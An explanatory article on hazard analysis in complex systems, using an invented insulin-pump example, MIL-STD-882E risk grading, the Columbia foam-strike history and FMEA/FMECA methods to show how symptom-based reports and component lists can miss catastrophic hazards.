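# How hazard analysis identifies catastrophic failures in complex systems

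## What is a hazard, and how does it differ from a failure or a symptom?

Hazard analysis is the organised search, before an accident, for the ways a system can cause serious loss. Engineers carry it out on aircraft, weapons, chemical plants and medical devices, ideally while the design is still easy to change. They record the results in a hazard catalogue, or hazard log, which has one report for each hazard. Much of the formal vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E.

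A loss is an outcome the analysis is meant to prevent. Most lists begin with death and injury, but Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for one of the newer methods, also includes pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. Leveson and Thomas let the system's stakeholders decide which losses to include. The military standard calls the event that causes the loss a "mishap".

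A hazard is a state of the system that, with unfavourable surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Radioactive material escapes, the wind blows it towards a nearby city, and people die. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, so the hazard is the release. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants, so "aircraft in flight" does not qualify, even though an aircraft must be flying before it can fall from the sky. Finally, a hazard must describe the whole system. Analysts often wrongly list "brake failure", "engine failure" and "hydraulic leak" as hazards, when each is a possible cause of one. An analyst who writes down "brake failure" will look for ways in which brakes break, and may never ask how a car with working brakes could fail to stop.

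A failure mode is a particular way in which a component stops doing its job, such as a valve sticking open. It is only one kind of cause. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the safety rule of a US Air Force test centre, also counts operator errors and conditions outside their limits as causes. An effect is anything that follows from a cause, whether near or far. A symptom is an observable sign that something is wrong, such as an alarm, an odd reading, visible damage or a complaint. Severity is how bad the worst credible consequence of a hazard is.

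### An insulin system

An automated insulin system can serve as an example. The system and all its figures are invented. It treats a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. A small computer, the controller, calculates a dose from the readings, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube into the body. The patient is asleep and alone in the house.

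The loss is death or serious injury. Two hazards lead to it:

- The system delivers insulin while the patient's glucose is low. Glucose then falls further, and the patient may have a seizure or lose consciousness.
- The system delivers no insulin for many hours. Acids then build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis, which can kill.

Neither state is certain to end in a loss, because a patient who is awake can drink some juice or change the tube. Sleep is the unfavourable condition under which either state can lead to a loss.

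The table follows one route to each hazard, from cause to loss.

| | Kinked tube | Meal not eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The patient rolls onto the tube | The patient announces a meal, then falls asleep before eating |
| Failure mode | Tube blocked | None |
| Effect | Insulin stops reaching the body and glucose climbs | The meal dose goes in and glucose falls |
| Hazard | No insulin for many hours | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
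| Loss | Death or serious injury | Death or serious injury |
| Possible symptoms | Blockage alarm, high readings, thirst | Low readings, sweating |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

Kinked tubes are common in real pumps. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists kinks, blockages, leaks and dislodged tubes as ways a patient can end up with too little insulin.

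A symptom is a sign of a problem, not a step in the causal chain that leads to harm. It can appear early, late or never, and silencing an alarm does not straighten the kinked tube that triggered it. A symptom also does not identify its cause, since a low glucose reading may mean low glucose or a bad sensor.

### Failures without hazards, and hazards without failures

Suppose the display goes dark at two in the morning. That is a failure mode, but the sensor, controller and pump keep working, the doses stay correct, and the system enters neither hazardous state. The dead display matters only if something else goes wrong and the patient wakes up and cannot see the reading.

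The uneaten meal is the opposite case. At 10 p.m. the patient enters a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the controller sets a dose of six units and spreads it over two hours, as its specification requires for a slow meal. The patient falls asleep without eating. By 11 p.m., glucose has dropped below 70 milligrams per decilitre, but the pump goes on to deliver the remaining three units because the specification requires the controller to complete every meal dose, on the assumption that food will raise glucose again. These figures are also illustrative. The sensor read correctly, the dose was right for the meal entered, and the pump delivered it exactly. It is fair to call the specification faulty, but inspecting the parts would not reveal the fault.

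Real insulin systems have hazards of this kind. Manufacturers sell some insulin at double the usual strength, labelled U200 rather than U100. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, a user who confuses the two can get twice or half the intended dose, which can cause low glucose or ketoacidosis. The mix-up can therefore lead towards either hazard, depending on which insulin the user mistakes for the other, even though every part works.

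Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. Following a test plan, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, but an antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted a better-placed missile in such a situation, and it launched a live one even though no component had failed.

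People often use "catastrophic failure mode" loosely to mean any route to catastrophe, including those in the missile and meal examples. Strictly, the phrase covers only routes in which a component stops doing its job. The military standard defines 49 terms, including "hazard" and "causal factor" but not "failure mode" or "symptom", so it doesn't settle which usage is correct. The loose usage does harm when a manager who wants to know every route to catastrophe asks for a list of catastrophic failure modes and receives only a list of parts that can break. The Arnold rule guards against this by requiring the analysis to address "the risk of the hazard not the failure".

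### Searching forward and backward

An analyst can work along the chain in either direction. A forward search starts from a cause, usually a component and one of its failure modes, and follows the effects. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) does this component by component. A backward search starts from a loss or a hazard and looks for what could cause it. Analysts use this approach to build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes behind one unwanted event.

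For the insulin system, forward search begins with a list of parts: sensor, controller, pump, tube, display, battery. The tube can kink, leak or come loose. If it kinks, insulin stops flowing, glucose climbs, and after some hours the system is in a hazardous state. If the display goes dark, there is little more to trace. Forward search is convenient because the analyst can use the parts list to tell when the work is done, but it can miss causes that aren't parts, such as an uneaten meal.

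Backward search might begin with "insulin delivered while glucose is low". Either the pump ran without a command, or the controller commanded the dose. If the controller commanded it, the sensor reading may have been too high, or the calculation may have allowed for food that the patient never ate. The analyst has reached the uneaten meal in three steps without assuming that anything broke. But the analyst has no parts list to show when the search is complete, and can start only from losses and hazards that somebody has already written down. A team that had listed only the first of the two insulin hazards could search backward from it thoroughly and still have no reason to examine a kinked tube.

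The two directions therefore cover each other's gaps, though not equally. Arnold Engineering Development Complex recommends fault trees without qualification, but FMEA only "in conjunction with another technique".

### The hazard report

Each hazard gets a report, which stays open while engineers decide what to do about it. The Department of Defense requires eight items in its tracking system: the hazard, the mishaps it could lead to, the risk assessments, the protective measures under consideration, the measures selected, the status, the evidence that the measures work, and a record of who accepted the remaining risk. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on hazard tracking, Thacker (2012) also lists items that a contract may add, including the system's operating mode, the hardware or software version, the causal factor and the effects. The required list has no separate field for a cause,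 and neither list has one for symptoms.

Thacker recommends a fuller description that names a source, a mechanism and an outcome. For example, bare skin touching (mechanism) a sharp edge (source) results in a cut (outcome). The sharp edge counts as a hazard under the military definition, which covers any condition that could lead to harm and is therefore much wider than Leveson and Thomas's definition.

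A report on the uneaten meal might look like this, with illustrative entries throughout.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system delivers insulin while the patient's glucose is low |
| Operating mode | Automatic, overnight |
| Causal factor | The patient announces a meal and does not eat it; the controller completes the dose regardless |
| Effects | Glucose keeps falling and the patient does not wake |
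| Mishap | Death or serious injury |
| Initial risk | 1C, High |
| Measures considered | Cut off the meal dose when glucose falls below 80 milligrams per decilitre; sound a bedside alarm; train patients to announce meals only at the table |
| Measure selected | Cut off the dose |
| Target risk | 1D, Serious |
| Verification | Simulated nights with an announced meal and no food |
| Status | Open |
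| Risk acceptance | Pending |

The measures follow the standard's order of preference: removing the hazard by design, changing the design to reduce the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. Arnold puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so it allows no probability grade better than C where a major protective measure depends on a person. Under that rule, the bedside alarm would leave this hazard at 1C, because it works only if the patient wakes and acts.

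### The severity and probability grid

Codes such as 1C come from a grid in MIL-STD-882. The first edition dates from July 1969, according to the cover of its successor, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). The current edition is E, issued in May 2012 and amended by Change 1 on 27 September 2023. Change 1 mainly added provisions on harm to civilians, and none of the edits listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) changes the grid. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported 62 gaps in the standard and said that an edition F still had to be recommended and approved. The Arnold rule, dated 1 May 2026, is still based on edition E with Change 1.

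The number in the code is the severity. Category 1, catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a cost of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a cost of at least $1 million. Marginal covers an injury that causes at least one lost working day, or a cost of at least $100,000, and negligible covers anything below that. Arnold requires its analysts to grade the worst credible mishap, one that is reasonable to suppose or has happened before. This leaves room for judgement, because a mishap that has never happened before counts only if someone persuades the others that it is reasonable to suppose.

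The letter, from A to E, stands for the probability, and the two together give a level of risk. A sixth letter, F, marks a hazard that the engineers have eliminated.

| Severity | A, frequent | B, probable | C, occasional | D, remote | E, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2, critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3, marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
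| 4, negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Under the standard, a catastrophic hazard is always at least a Medium risk unless engineers remove it, and training or warnings do not count as removal. The labels are a convention, however. Arnold changes the standard's Medium to Low in its own grid, so a catastrophic but improbable hazard is a Low risk there.

A probability also needs a stated exposure. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a fatal overnight low is 1 in 10,000 over the life of one pump. For a single patient, that is Remote, meaning unlikely but possible. Across 100,000 pumps, it amounts to about ten deaths. The standard allows for this by defining each grade a second time for a whole fleet, where a Remote mishap "can reasonably be expected to occur".

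Severity has no such second wording, and its top category has no upper limit. The catalogue therefore lists as category 1 both a hazard that threatens one patient, such as a kinked tube, and one that threatens the users of 100,000 pumps, such as a faulty dosing rule that the manufacturer sends to all of them in one night.

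## Why can reports organised by symptoms miss a catastrophe?

Organisations mostly learn about faults from people who notice something odd, such as a patient who phones the manufacturer or a technician who finds a dent. Staff tend to file these reports by symptom, under headings like "sensor reads high" or "tile damaged". This helps them order spares and plan repairs, but it is dangerous to treat the files as a hazard catalogue, because how a symptom looks is a poor guide to how much harm its cause can do.

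Suppose in one year the manufacturer of the insulin system receives 1,000 complaints that the sensor reads high. (All figures for this system are again illustrative.) Nearly all the callers noticed during the day that the reading did not match how they felt. They pricked a finger to check, replaced the sensor, and came to no harm. An engineer files the complaints together under "sensor reads high" and grades the entry negligible.

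Now the same fault occurs at two in the morning. The patient's glucose is 100 milligrams per decilitre, which is normal, but the sensor reads 250. The controller has a target of 110 and is programmed to expect one unit of insulin to lower glucose by 50, so it orders 2.8 units. That is enough to lower glucose by 140, which is more than the patient's entire 100. When the true figure has dropped to 40, the sensor still reads 190, which is above the target, so the controller does not cut off the insulin. The low-glucose alarm sounds at a reading of 70, but because the sensor reads 150 too high, the true figure would have to fall to minus 80, which is impossible. The file lists this fault as a nuisance, yet it can kill the patient without setting off an alarm.

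### How a hazard drops out of the file

The engineer graded the entry's severity by what had happened to the people who called. Severity is supposed to reflect the worst credible consequence, but a complaint file holds only consequences that have already occurred, mostly to people well enough to call. If a patient dies in the night, nobody calls to report that the sensor read high. The manufacturer may receive a report of the death weeks later under a different heading, or may never receive one.

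A single heading also mixes causes that need different treatment. A reading of 250 may be correct because the tube has kinked and no insulin is arriving, and the patient then urgently needs insulin. If the sensor is wrong, more insulin may kill the patient. If engineers trace 900 of the 1,000 complaints to a weak adhesive, change it and close the heading, they also stop investigating the other 100, which may come from a fault in the sensor's electronics.

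Some sequences of events lead to a loss without a warning sign, or with one that appears when nobody is awake to see it. In this system, the dose calculation and the low-glucose alarm both depend on one sensor, so the error that causes the overdose also stops the alarm from sounding. If staff add entries only for symptoms that someone has observed, the report will leave out these sequences.

Reporting thresholds remove more cases. Because no company can investigate everything, this one opens an investigation only when a customer returns the sensor, which 40 of the 1,000 do. Anyone who later looks for trends in the investigations will have only those 40 cases. If the fault becomes twice as common but customers return no more sensors than before, the investigations will not show the increase.

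After a hundred calls about the same problem, support staff recognise the complaint and close it as a known issue. That label should mean that somebody has found the cause and shown that it is harmless, but staff may start using it for any complaint they have heard before.

Each of these habits is defensible at a repair desk, but much harder to defend when managers use the same records to decide whether a vehicle is safe to fly, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle.

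### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Sixteen days earlier, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the External Tank, which held the Shuttle's liquid fuel and oxygen. The foam breached the heat shield on the leading edge of the left wing, according to the investigators' summary published by the news site Spaceflight Now.

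The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem back to the first Shuttle flight. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, so designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. They specified a heat shield that could withstand an impact of just 0.006 foot-pounds. Even a thumbnail pressed lightly into some parts of it leaves a mark. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

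Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Board, described the resulting conflict between NASA's own documents and the history of a hundred or so flights at a news conference that Spaceflight Now covered. The documents required that nothing hit the orbiter, and they placed the heat shield in the highest class of critical items.

Dents were a symptom with many causes. The Board judged that foam caused most of them, but ice, launch-pad hardware, tiny meteoroids and runway debris also left dents. In December 1988 the orbiter *Atlantis* returned from mission STS-27R with 707 dents and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later told the Board that without the plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. Engineers traced the debris to the nose cap of a booster rocket, switched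 to a better material there, and closed the issue before the next flight. The repair was sensible, but it addressed only one source of debris. Other sources could still knock off a tile, possibly one with no plate behind it.

A more direct warning came in March 1992. *Atlantis* landed after STS-45 with two gouges in the leading edge of its right wing, the larger about 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the case as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris". Later laboratory tests found fragments of steel, aluminium and titanium in the panel but did not establish where they came from. Someone working from a list of ways the heat shield could be breached would have had good reason to group this flight with STS-27R, but NASA's staff treated the two as separate anomalies with separate explanations.

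The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramps, which were wedges of foam shaped by hand at the forward struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. The Board found seven cases of foam loss from these ramps, all from the left one. STS-107, *Columbia*'s last mission, flew after STS-112 and STS-113 because mission numbers do not follow the order of flight.

| Mission | Launch | Foam missing from the left ramp | What NASA did |
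|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly; closed it after repairing the orbiter's tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | The edge of a hole up to 28 inches across | Declared an anomaly; blamed trapped gas and made vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Declared two anomalies; closed one as an accepted risk, the other as no safety issue |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until after the accident |
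| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until after the accident |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declared no anomaly; asked the tank engineers to study the cause |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | The piece that struck the left wing | Treated the strike as a maintenance matter during the flight |

Once NASA formally labelled a problem an "in-flight anomaly", a named part of the organisation had to solve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. But managers declared the STS-7 anomaly, the first entry in the table, resolved because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the flight-readiness papers for the next mission did not mention correcting the foam loss.

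### Hazard Report 37

The foam did have a hazard report, Integration Hazard Report 37. Its title begins "Degraded Functioning of Orbiter TPS or Damage to the Windows" (TPS is the thermal protection system, or heat shield) and then gives the cause as material coming off the tank or the boosters. The title presents the damage as the effect and does not mention the possible loss of the orbiter and its crew.

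Even so, a degraded heat shield reasonably counts as a hazard under the definition in the previous section, because it is an unwanted state of the whole vehicle that the heat of re-entry can turn into a loss. In the case of *Columbia*, NASA had recorded this hazard but then closed the report based on symptoms.

The closure followed STS-50, when the foam left a gouge nine inches long, four and a half wide and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history. The Integration Office, which dealt with hazards that crossed from one part of the Shuttle to another, recorded in the report that the damage was shallow, that aerodynamic forces had not caused the tile loss, and that the foam had come off because of "inadequate venting". Two days before the next launch, the office closed the anomaly as an "accepted flight risk". The first finding describes the damage one piece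 of foam did to one area of tile, and none of the three findings covers what a heavier piece, or one that hit the wing's leading edge, might do.

The closure also did not meet NASA's own definition of an accepted risk, which had to be known and understood, impossible to eliminate completely, and unlikely to recur. Foam had been coming off for eleven years, and it came off the same ramp again four months later. Tests after the accident also cast doubt on the trapped-gas explanation, suggesting that other mechanisms might be at work.

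Meanwhile the engineers responsible for the tank closed their own anomaly from the same flight as "not considered a flight or safety issue". That label meant the event posed no threat, whereas an accepted risk is a threat that managers have decided to live with. The Board found that Shuttle managers came to confuse the two over the following decade.

Nobody had to reopen the report when foam came off again. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the Shuttle's standard required engineers to revisit a hazard only for a new or changed design. It had no procedure for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly, or even for checking whether an anomaly belonged to a known hazard. It also let engineers close a hazard once they had planned a remedy, even if they had not yet put it in place. The Columbia Accident Investigation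 Board judged Report 37 "ineffectual as a decision aid" and found many other hazard reports that relied on phrases such as "believed" or on the experience of previous flights.

### When a problem becomes familiar

NASA called a problem "in-family" if its staff had experienced, analysed and understood it before. Performance outside the permitted limits could also count as in-family if the programme approved it. After foam came off during two flights in 1993, managers closed the anomalies partly because they considered the debris in-family.

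The label also determined who reviewed a problem. In 1981 NASA set up a safety review panel to examine new hazards and the reasons for closing old ones. By 2000 the Shuttle programme office had taken over the panel from the safety organisation, and programme staff outnumbered the safety engineers on it. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report that the panel by then reviewed only "out-of-family" issues, which excluded the foam.

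One foam problem did prompt an investigation. *Columbia*, launched on STS-87 in November 1997, came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. Analysts compared the count with 71 similar flights and declared it out-of-family, meaning outside the expected range. Engineers found that a new chemical used to blow the foam was making popcorn-sized bits come off earlier than usual. Over nine missions they thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes, and managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that shedding had only returned to its previous level.

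The comparison could detect changes in the amount of debris, but it could not show whether the usual amount was safe, because it used that amount as its standard. It also counted hits, and the number of hits is a poor measure of the danger from any one of them. A shower of popcorn-sized bits raises the count more than a single piece the size of a briefcase, which may add only one hit.

### The strike that NASA did not log

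On 7 October 2002, STS-112 lost a block of foam from the left bipod ramp. The foam hit a ring at the base of one of the booster rockets and tore a hole about four inches wide and three deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, as the agency had for every earlier bipod loss that it knew of. The programme's managers instead gave the tank engineers an "action" to find the cause. Its deadline fell after the next launch and later slipped until after STS-107.

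The label had two effects. Programme rules required the next flight's readiness review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions, so the papers for the STS-107 review contain no discussion of the foam. Staff also entered a foam strike in the Shuttle's problem-reporting database only if NASA had declared it an in-flight anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that this practice "masks the full extent of the foam debris trends". NASA had declared only three of the six bipod foam losses before *Columbia*'s last flight to be in-flight anomalies. It had classed another as an action, and nobody had spotted the other two.

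Some foam losses may also have gone unrecorded, because only 72 of the 113 missions left pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam. Foam came off the ramp on seven of those 72, a rate of about 10%. Yet before STS-113, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. The office had used 61 flights, which excluded the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50, and had assumed that the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, was as likely to shed it as the left.

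Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* recounts that engineers spotted the foam strike on *Columbia*'s STS-107 flight on film the morning after launch. The film showed the impact but not how badly it had damaged the wing. In 1988 the crew of STS-27R had inspected their heat shield with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm, but *Columbia* was flying without an arm. Engineers asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, and managers turned them down. The managers had begun the flight believing that foam strikes did not threaten safety, and they expected the engineers to prove otherwise. The engineers estimated tile damage with a model calibrated on pieces about 400 times smaller than the foam that hit *Columbia*. They knew that the foam might have hit the leading edge of the wing, but they did not cover damage there in their briefings to managers.

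### What 112 flights could show

At the readiness review for STS-113, Jerry Smelser, the manager of the tank project, presented the case for flying. One of his arguments was that foam had not caused any "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights. He did not claim that the tank had stopped shedding foam. A short calculation shows how little the 112-flight record rules out.

Suppose that foam has the same probability *p* of destroying the orbiter on every flight, and that flights are independent of one another. The probability of *n* flights without such a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

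(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 112 flights the bound is about 2.7%, or one orbiter in every 37 flights. This is an upper limit, so the real risk could have been far lower, but NASA could not tell from the flight record whether it was low or high. If foam destroyed one orbiter in every 100 flights on average, NASA would still have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no losses in 112. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, it would have needed 3,000 flights. At the five launches a year that NASA (2007) planned after the accident, that would have taken 600 years.

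In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck broke the risk from the shuttle's tiles into a series of probabilities: that debris or a poor bond loosens a tile, that neighbouring tiles come off too, that heat burns through the gap, and that the burn disables something essential. They put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. About 15% of the tile area carried 85% of the risk, which gave managers a reason to ask where a piece of debris had struck. A count of safe landings could not have given them that reason. The study rested on limited data and did not cover the leading-edge panels that failed on *Columbia*.

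The figure of 112 also overstated the evidence in another way, because most of those flights did not test the danger in question. Smelser's slide listed three known flights with foam loss from a bipod ramp. The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for only three trials, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 63%. If all six losses that the Board later identified are counted, the bound is still 39%. The record was therefore consistent with a substantial chance that the next large piece of foam would destroy the orbiter.

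The same correction applies to the insulin sensor. If there were a thousand high readings without a death, but only 20 of them occurred while the patient was asleep, the upper bound on a sleeping patient's risk of death is about 14% per reading, rather than the 0.3% that the full thousand seem to give.

### Would a better catalogue have saved *Columbia*?

The Board thought that updating Report 37 after STS-112 would have forced engineers to consider why foam came off and what it could do to the heat shield. That is plausible, but NASA was also under pressure to keep to its schedule. It was working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching a section of the International Space Station, and a long delay to STS-113 would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. Managers who wanted to fly might have found a reassuring way to classify the foam loss however the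 reports were organised.

The foam also stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld note that the waiver for foam shedding was one of more than 3,000, which let the Shuttle fly with critical items that engineers could not redesign or replace. When thousands of entries carry the top severity grade, the grade doesn't help anyone choose which to look at first.

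After the accident, NASA changed its reporting and analysis. Staff had to log every reportable problem during a mission as an in-flight anomaly, a rule meant to remove personal judgement from the decision. Any anomaly that raised the risk needed approval through the hazard-report process, which linked symptoms to hazards as the earlier system had not. NASA also reviewed its accepted risks and rewrote the hazard reports for the tank. To work out what debris could do, engineers listed the parts that might shed material, along with the debris's size, shape and likely release time, and calculated more than a billion possible flight paths.

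The next mission, STS-114 in July 2005, also lost several unexpectedly large pieces of foam, though at a point in the ascent when they posed little risk to the orbiter. One had peeled away through a process that the new analysis had not included. Engineers then raised the number of foam sources they modelled from four to 30, and the number of ways foam could fail from four to seven. Even when they started from causes, they could overlook some, so they still needed the reports from each flight to find what they had missed.

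### Where symptoms are the better guide

In an emergency there may be no time to find the cause. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators also saw a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. It took them more than two hours to stop the leak, and by then the core was badly damaged.

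The plant's emergency procedures were "event-based". Each one covered a particular accident, such as a leak or a broken steam pipe, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to improve their procedures, and the industry rewrote them around symptoms. Operators now go through a short list of checks on essential functions, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. If the core is too hot, they restore cooling whatever the cause, and they can keep investigating while they do.

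There is a strong case for organising a response by symptoms, because operators have only minutes and need an action that is safe under every likely explanation. This reasoning does not apply to the catalogue, because analysts have months and need the explanations themselves, including those that produce no symptoms. The operators' procedures also depend on this analysis. At Three Mile Island, a high water level reading misled the operators, and it took analysis to establish which combinations of readings reliably show that a core is short of water.

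A manufacturer can keep its catalogue organised by hazard and add an index of signs. Part of the index for the insulin system might look like this.

| Sign | Possible cause | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| High reading | Kinked tube | No insulin for many hours |
| High reading | Sensor reads too high | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
| Low reading | Meal announced but not eaten | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
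| Low reading | Sensor reads too low, so the controller withholds insulin | No insulin for many hours |
| None | Sensor reads too high while the patient sleeps alone | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |

Either kind of reading can point to either hazard, so the instructions for a patient who is awake should begin with a finger-prick test, not insulin or sugar. In the last row, the patient has nothing to respond to, so only a design change, such as a second sensor or a limit on how much insulin the controller may deliver overnight, can deal with the hazard. Engineers will make that change only if they find the hazard without waiting for a complaint.

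## What does a list of component failures find, and what does it miss?

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the forward search through the parts list, lets engineers look for hazards before anyone complains. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. Engineers still use a later version, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, although the department cancelled it in 1998. Analysts call the method FMECA when they also rank the failure modes by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

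### Filling in the worksheet

Analysts first agree on what counts as a failure in measurable terms, such as a pump delivering less than 90% of the dose the controller ordered. (All figures for the insulin system are again illustrative.) They also decide how finely to divide the system, for example whether to treat the pump as a single item or give its motor, gears and circuit board separate rows.

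For each item, they then list every failure mode they can think of, with its likely causes. They trace the effects from the item to its assembly and then to the whole system. They also note how anyone would detect the failure and grade its severity. Three rows for the insulin pump might look like this.

| Item | Tube | Motor | Alarm sounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Blocked | Keeps running after the dose is complete | Makes no sound |
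| Possible cause | The patient lies on it | An electronic switch sticks on | A broken wire |
| Effect on the item | Insulin stops flowing | The motor turns without a command | Silence |
| Effect on the pump | Pressure builds up behind the blockage | The pump delivers insulin that the controller did not order | The pump cannot wake the patient |
| Effect on the system | No insulin for many hours | Insulin delivered while glucose is low | None, while everything else works |
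| Detection | Blockage alarm | Low-glucose alarm | None until someone tests it |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Negligible |

The Department of Defense defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure "is observed", which nearly equates it with a symptom. But the department also uses the term "undetectable failure" for one that gives the operator no sign. The dead sounder is one example. No patient would report it, because nobody notices that an alarm is broken until it fails to go off. FMEA can find such a failure because the analyst starts from the part.

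Analysts usually assume that only one thing has failed at a time and that everything else is normal, including the power supply and any commands from software. This keeps the work manageable, but it affects the grades. Analysts rely on the alarm to detect a blocked tube, yet they grade an alarm failure as negligible because they assume the tube is clear. If the patient rolls onto the tube on a night when the sounder is dead, no insulin arrives and no alarm goes off, but none of the three rows covers that combination. When a failure would stay hidden, a careful analyst would also ask what a second failure could do.

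### Where the failure modes come from

The worksheet has a column for failure modes but no method for finding them. Some teams use general prompts: the part does nothing, does too much, does too little, works intermittently, or acts when it should not. The last prompt would lead an analyst to the motor that keeps running.

Teams also use published data. The Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-217 is used to predict the reliability of electronic equipment. Catalogues such as FMD-97 give failure-mode distributions, which show how a component's failures divide among its modes. For example, the pump's motor might stop in 70% of its failures, run slowly in 20% and fail to stop in 10%.

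A manufacturer can supplement handbook data with what its technicians find when they open returned pumps. Returns show how parts fail in real use, including ways that no handbook mentions, but they cover only the parts that customers send back. A new kind of part has no returns and no published distribution of failure modes, so engineers have to work out from its physics how it might fail, or use the record of a part that seems similar. If they overlook a failure mode, the worksheet won't show that it is missing.

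### Ranking failures by criticality

A worksheet for a real device may have hundreds of rows, and engineers have to decide which to deal with first. The 1980 standard includes a formula for this, which Tractian's *FMECA (Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis)*, a glossary page from a maintenance company, gives as

*C* = β × α × λ × *t*

Here λ is the part's failure rate, and *t* is its operating time. The mode ratio, α, is the share of the part's failures that take one particular form, so the ratios for all of a part's modes add up to 1. The last term, β, is the probability that a failure in this mode leads to the effect the analyst is worried about.

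Suppose the pump's motor fails twice in every million hours, one failure in ten leaves it running, and half of those kill or seriously injure the patient. A year has 8,760 hours, so

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.000002 × 8,760 ≈ 0.0009

That is a little under one death or serious injury a year for every 1,000 pumps, or about 88 a year among 100,000 pumps.

The answer is less precise than it looks because one of its inputs, β, is largely guesswork. Engineers can measure a motor's failure rate on a test bench, but they cannot test on sleeping patients how often the failure is fatal. They have to estimate β, allowing for the chance that an alarm sounds and that the patient or a partner wakes up. If the team chose a β of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the result would fall from 88 cases a year to about 18 without any change to the pump.

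The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, and ReliaSoft, a supplier of reliability software, notes that the formula is meant for low rates. A constant rate fairly describes parts that fail by chance at any age. It describes a motor with bearings that wear out less well, because the average rate over the motor's life understates the danger in its last year.

### The risk priority number

Many teams have no failure rates to put into the formula, so they score each failure mode on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The scores usually run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

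Suppose the motor that keeps running scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, so its number is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A sensor patch that peels off, leaving the patient without automatic dosing until morning, scores 5 on each scale, so its number is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A team that works down the list from the highest number will improve the patch's glue before it deals with the motor, even though the motor failure can kill the patient.

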